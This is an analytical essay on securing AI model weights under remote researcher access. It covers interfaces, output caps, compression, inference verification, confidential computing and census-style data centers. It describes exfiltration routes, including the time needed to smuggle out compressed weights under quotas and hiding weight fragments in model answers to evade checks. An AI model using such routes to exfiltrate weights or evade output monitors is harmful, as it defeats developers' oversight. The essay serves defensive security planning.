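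In an earlier example, ten performers each had a 0.5% yearly risk of a leak, half from their 50 staff and half from their copy and systems, so the program's total risk was 4.9%. Suppose instead that one performer keeps the only copy, and the 450 staff of the other nine work on it through a system that stops nine in ten of their attempts to take the weights. The central performer keeps its 0.5% risk and the remote staff add about 0.2%, for a total of about 0.7%. Even if holding the only copy made theft more likely, the total risk could rise nearly sevenfold before the program would be worse off than with ten copies.

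The nine-in-ten figure is invented. How close a real system comes to it depends on what researchers may do with the weights and how much data can leave the site.

### Three ways to work on the weights

From SL3 upward, RAND recommends placing every copy of the weights behind at least one of three interfaces, though the security team may reject some of these interfaces or add others.

The first offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and thinks would be hard to abuse. For ordinary questions, a researcher sends text and gets back the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One runs the researcher's input, already converted into numbers, through the model and returns the final layer's output. The researcher works out how that output should change, and the other function passes the corrections back through the model. These functions are enough to test a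 model for dangerous abilities or adapt it to a new task, but a researcher who wants to see what happens halfway through the model has to ask for a new function and wait for a review.

If 500 researchers each asked for one new function a month, and each review took two hours, the work would occupy about six full-time reviewers. They would review 6,000 functions a year, and one bad approval might be enough to leak the weights. The chance of such a leak grows with the number of requests, and so with the number of researchers, unless something else limits what a bad function can send out.

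RAND's second interface lets researchers run any code on the system that holds the weights. One channel only takes code and data in, and the other returns output at a slow, fixed rate. This suits most interpretability research. For example, a researcher can record the model's internal states while it processes a million words, train tools on those records inside the system, and take out a few charts and a summary.

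The third is an isolated room, where researchers use the weights freely but can't bring devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most freedom, but expensive and hard to scale. A room with ten desks, open 250 days a year, gives 50 researchers 50 days each, or 500 researchers five days each.

According to RAND, the popular debugging and interpretability software that assumes full access to the weights fits none of the three interfaces. It should still run inside the isolated room, where full access is allowed, but researchers normally run it on networked machines. Using the second interface would require rewriting the tools so that the bulky data stays inside.

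### Why personal quotas bring the head count back

RAND offers its output limits as examples, and they are inconsistent. For researchers who run their own code, it suggests keeping their total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also describes a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is within that limit. (RAND equates this rate to about 100 bits a second, but it is nearer 900, so RAND may have meant bytes.) But the monthly quota described earlier, one gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 accounts, would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year.

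Fifty such accounts can take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of the model, compared with the 1% limit. Even a single account, at 12 gigabytes a year, exceeds the limit. The server in RAND's example would need more than three months to deliver one researcher's monthly quota.

Personal quotas also tie the risk to the number of people again, because doubling the accounts doubles the amount of data that can leave. A total cap stays the same whether the program has 50 accounts or 5,000. RAND's limit on the number of accounts does cap the total, but only until the program raises that limit to admit another group.

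The size of the file matters as much as the cap. RAND assumes a smaller effective size partly because a thief might take only 4 bits of each weight, which would shrink a model stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. Weights can be compressed further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size, and after some retraining it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They think larger models might shrink a hundredfold or more. The evidence for that is weaker, because for large models they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the restored model worked.

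The table shows how long a thief who controls every account would need to copy a one-terabyte model, assuming quotas build up evenly over the month.

| Size of the copy | 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 500 accounts with 1 GB a month each | Any number of accounts, 10 GB a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (the full file) | 20 months | 2 months | 100 years |
| 250 GB (4 bits per weight) | 5 months | 15 days | 25 years |
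| 62.5 GB (a sixteenth) | 5 weeks | 4 days | 6 years |
| 10 GB (a hundredth) | 6 days | 15 hours | 1 year |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model stolen over many years may lose its value before the thief has all of it. But in the last row, even the total cap gives only a year of protection. To get ten years against hundredfold compression, a planner would need a cap of about one gigabyte a year. RAND's 1% comes to the same figure if the planner applies it to an effective size of 100 gigabytes, after the tenfold reduction that RAND recommends.

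If 500 researchers share one gigabyte a year, each gets two megabytes, or roughly 300,000 words of plain text. That is plenty for results and tables but far too little for raw data. If a model represents each token at each layer with 10,000 two-byte numbers, recording one layer for a million tokens takes 20 gigabytes, twenty times the whole program's yearly allowance.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests keeping the weights in an inner data center and having approved researchers work on servers in a second zone next to it. Both zones would have limits on how much data they can send out. Researchers could keep 20 gigabytes of data, for example, in the second zone and analyze it there for as long as they like, since much research data never needs to leave a local network.

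Under a total cap, each new group shrinks everyone's share, so access becomes less convenient as the program grows, and researchers will ask for a higher cap. If the program raises the cap every time it expands, the cap works like personal quotas, because the total again grows with the number of researchers.

### When the same site serves the public

These caps are realistic for a site that only does research, but a site that also serves customers sends out far more data. Rinberg and colleagues say that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers. RAND's example limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights a year across all connections, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. For a one-terabyte model, that allows about 140 megabytes a day. A service that sent out 200 gigabytes a day would exceed the limit by a factor of more than a thousand.

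Compression can reduce the amount of data that has to leave the site. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, earlier methods could shrink text to about a tenth of its size by using a language model to predict it. Rewriting each answer more briefly first brings this down to about 3%. In a more extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only the ten replies have to leave the site. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones. Customers might accept a shortened or reconstructed answer, but it won't work for researchers who need to know exactly what the large model wrote.

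Another approach is to check the model's answers as they are sent out. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a computer that starts from the same random seed should make nearly the same choices. Rinberg and colleagues use a separate, trusted server to rerun the model and judge whether it could plausibly have produced each word. An intruder who hides pieces of the weights in customers' answers has to change some of the words, and the check flags the changes. Small hardware differences leave some room for hidden data, but the method limited it to less than 0.5% of the traffic on a model with 30 billion weights. In their example of a one-terabyte model, the check raises the time needed to smuggle out the weights undetected from about one day to more than 200.

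The check detects tampering but doesn't block it. It would also do little about researchers who run their own code, because a trusted server that reran a program written to return weights would get the same output and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover cases where the system is meant to reveal the weights. The check therefore suits ordinary questions, and the second interface still needs its cap.

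Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, put the chance at about 25% that upload limits could cheaply stop anyone from stealing the weights without physically entering the data center. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that they are a useful line of defense. He isn't a security expert, and he said the answer depends on how much text a developer's best model generates, which only the developer knows. Anthropic says that introducing limits on outgoing traffic forced it to learn how data leaves its systems. That knowledge is useful because a total cap works only if it covers every route out.

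The simplest way to give outside researchers remote access is to host a separate copy of the weights at a site that serves no customers. The program then has two copies to protect, no matter how many researchers join.

### Hiding the weights from the machine's owner

Confidential computing protects data from the people who run a computer while the computer is processing that data. The processor creates an encryption key inside a sealed area and proves to the owner of the weights which program is running there. The owner then sends encrypted weights that only the sealed program can decrypt, and the program returns only the model's answers.

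If confidential computing worked perfectly, a university could host a copy of the model that its administrators could not read, and a cloud company's operators would no longer have access to the weights. RAND reported overwhelming agreement among its experts that the technology was the right next step, although it was not ready for general use in 2024. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes confidential computing among the basic protections for AI systems.

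RAND requires that the key never leave the sealed area, that the area run only audited and signed code, and that the hardware resist physical tampering. As of RAND's 2024 study, the sealed areas built into AI chips did not meet the last requirement. *CloakLM* (2026) describes further gaps at companies that run models on rented hardware. Other customers' virtual machines, neighboring chips on the same network, or someone who taps the connections between components might be able to read weights from a chip's memory. *CloakLM* proposes scrambling how the weights are laid out in that memory, so that a raw copy is harder to piece together. Because its case for scrambling depends on these gaps being serious, independent tests would be better evidence of how serious they are.

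Confidential computing also can't protect the weights from code running inside the sealed area. If outside researchers can run any code there, a dishonest one can write code that outputs the weights. Confidential computing therefore works best when researchers can use only reviewed functions, where the signed code does only a few known things.

### Research data centers and UK Biobank

Statistical agencies have long faced a similar problem with census and tax records. The US Census Bureau and its partners run more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of them at universities. Researchers need an approved project and a background check, and they take a lifelong oath to keep the data confidential. They work at a terminal in a secure room while the data stay on the government's central servers, and staff check every result before it leaves. Opening a new center therefore gives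 more researchers access without creating another copy of the records.

The agency has a person check every result from census data, however small, because a single line in a table can reveal one company's sales. A single line of a model's weights reveals almost nothing, so a cap on the volume of output can replace much of this review, and it avoids errors caused by tired or lenient reviewers.

For years, UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, let approved researchers download the data. It opened a remote analysis platform in 2021 and later made the platform the normal way to work. But it cannot control the copies researchers had already downloaded, and participants' data were still turning up on public websites in 2025 and 2026. A developer that has already sent weights to ten performers would have the same problem. Moving them to remote access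 would stop the number of copies from growing, but the developer would have to rely on each performer to delete its files and backups.

UK Biobank's case also shows that a remote platform doesn't necessarily limit how much data researchers can take out. If they can export large files from it, they can still download the data, but more slowly.

Government laboratories have begun to share models in this way. In 2025 OpenAI arranged to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so that three national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) can use one copy. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, a platform that would bring together federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, with security rules for outside collaborators. Such a platform limits the number of copies only if laboratories use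 it instead of keeping local copies, and if they do both, it adds another site to protect.

### What a central site leaves open

The most common complaint is that remote access hinders research, and the experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about how much. The effect depends largely on the kind of work. Testing a model's answers is almost as easy under remote access, but someone who debugs a new training method may need to look at unexpected things dozens of times a day, and a two-day wait for each new function would make that work impossible. A program could let the few people who do such work use the isolated room and give everyone else capped access. Thiergart and colleagues propose going further with Weight Enclaves, where all direct work on the weights would happen, including the developer's own.

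A central site still has administrators, and they can account for most of the risk from people. If 30 administrators can copy the file freely and a remote researcher poses a tenth of the risk of an administrator, 300 researchers pose the same total risk as the administrators. Cutting the administrators to 15 would offset the addition of 150 researchers. Anyone who can raise the output cap should be counted as an administrator, which is a good reason to build the cap into the cables, so that raising it requires entering the building and changing the equipment. Redwood Research also proposes giving the building a single entrance, searching everyone who leaves, and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another.

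Everyone depends on the same site, so a fire or a failed update stops work at every performer. Any user could also exploit a flaw in the boundary between researchers' code and the weights. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest rate in the earlier range, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 users turns out to be a thief in a year, so the site has to be secure even when one of its users is hostile. An intruder who can't get the weights out might still use the model on the site's own machines, without the usual safeguards. Redwood Research thinks this is probably less bad than theft but could still do great harm, and guesses that a developer could make it hard for an intruder to do this without eventually being noticed.

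Finally, an output cap does little to protect know-how, which may fit in a few sentences. Ten gigabytes a year also allows more than 1.5 billion words of the model's answers, and a dishonest user could train an imitation on them. Brown and colleagues say that such imitations typically perform much worse than the original. The techniques researchers learn from working inside the system are harder to contain, and the number of people who know them grows with every group the program admits. To protect these techniques, a developer needs the census bureau's methods, including reading what leaves the system and holding people to confidentiality after they leave.
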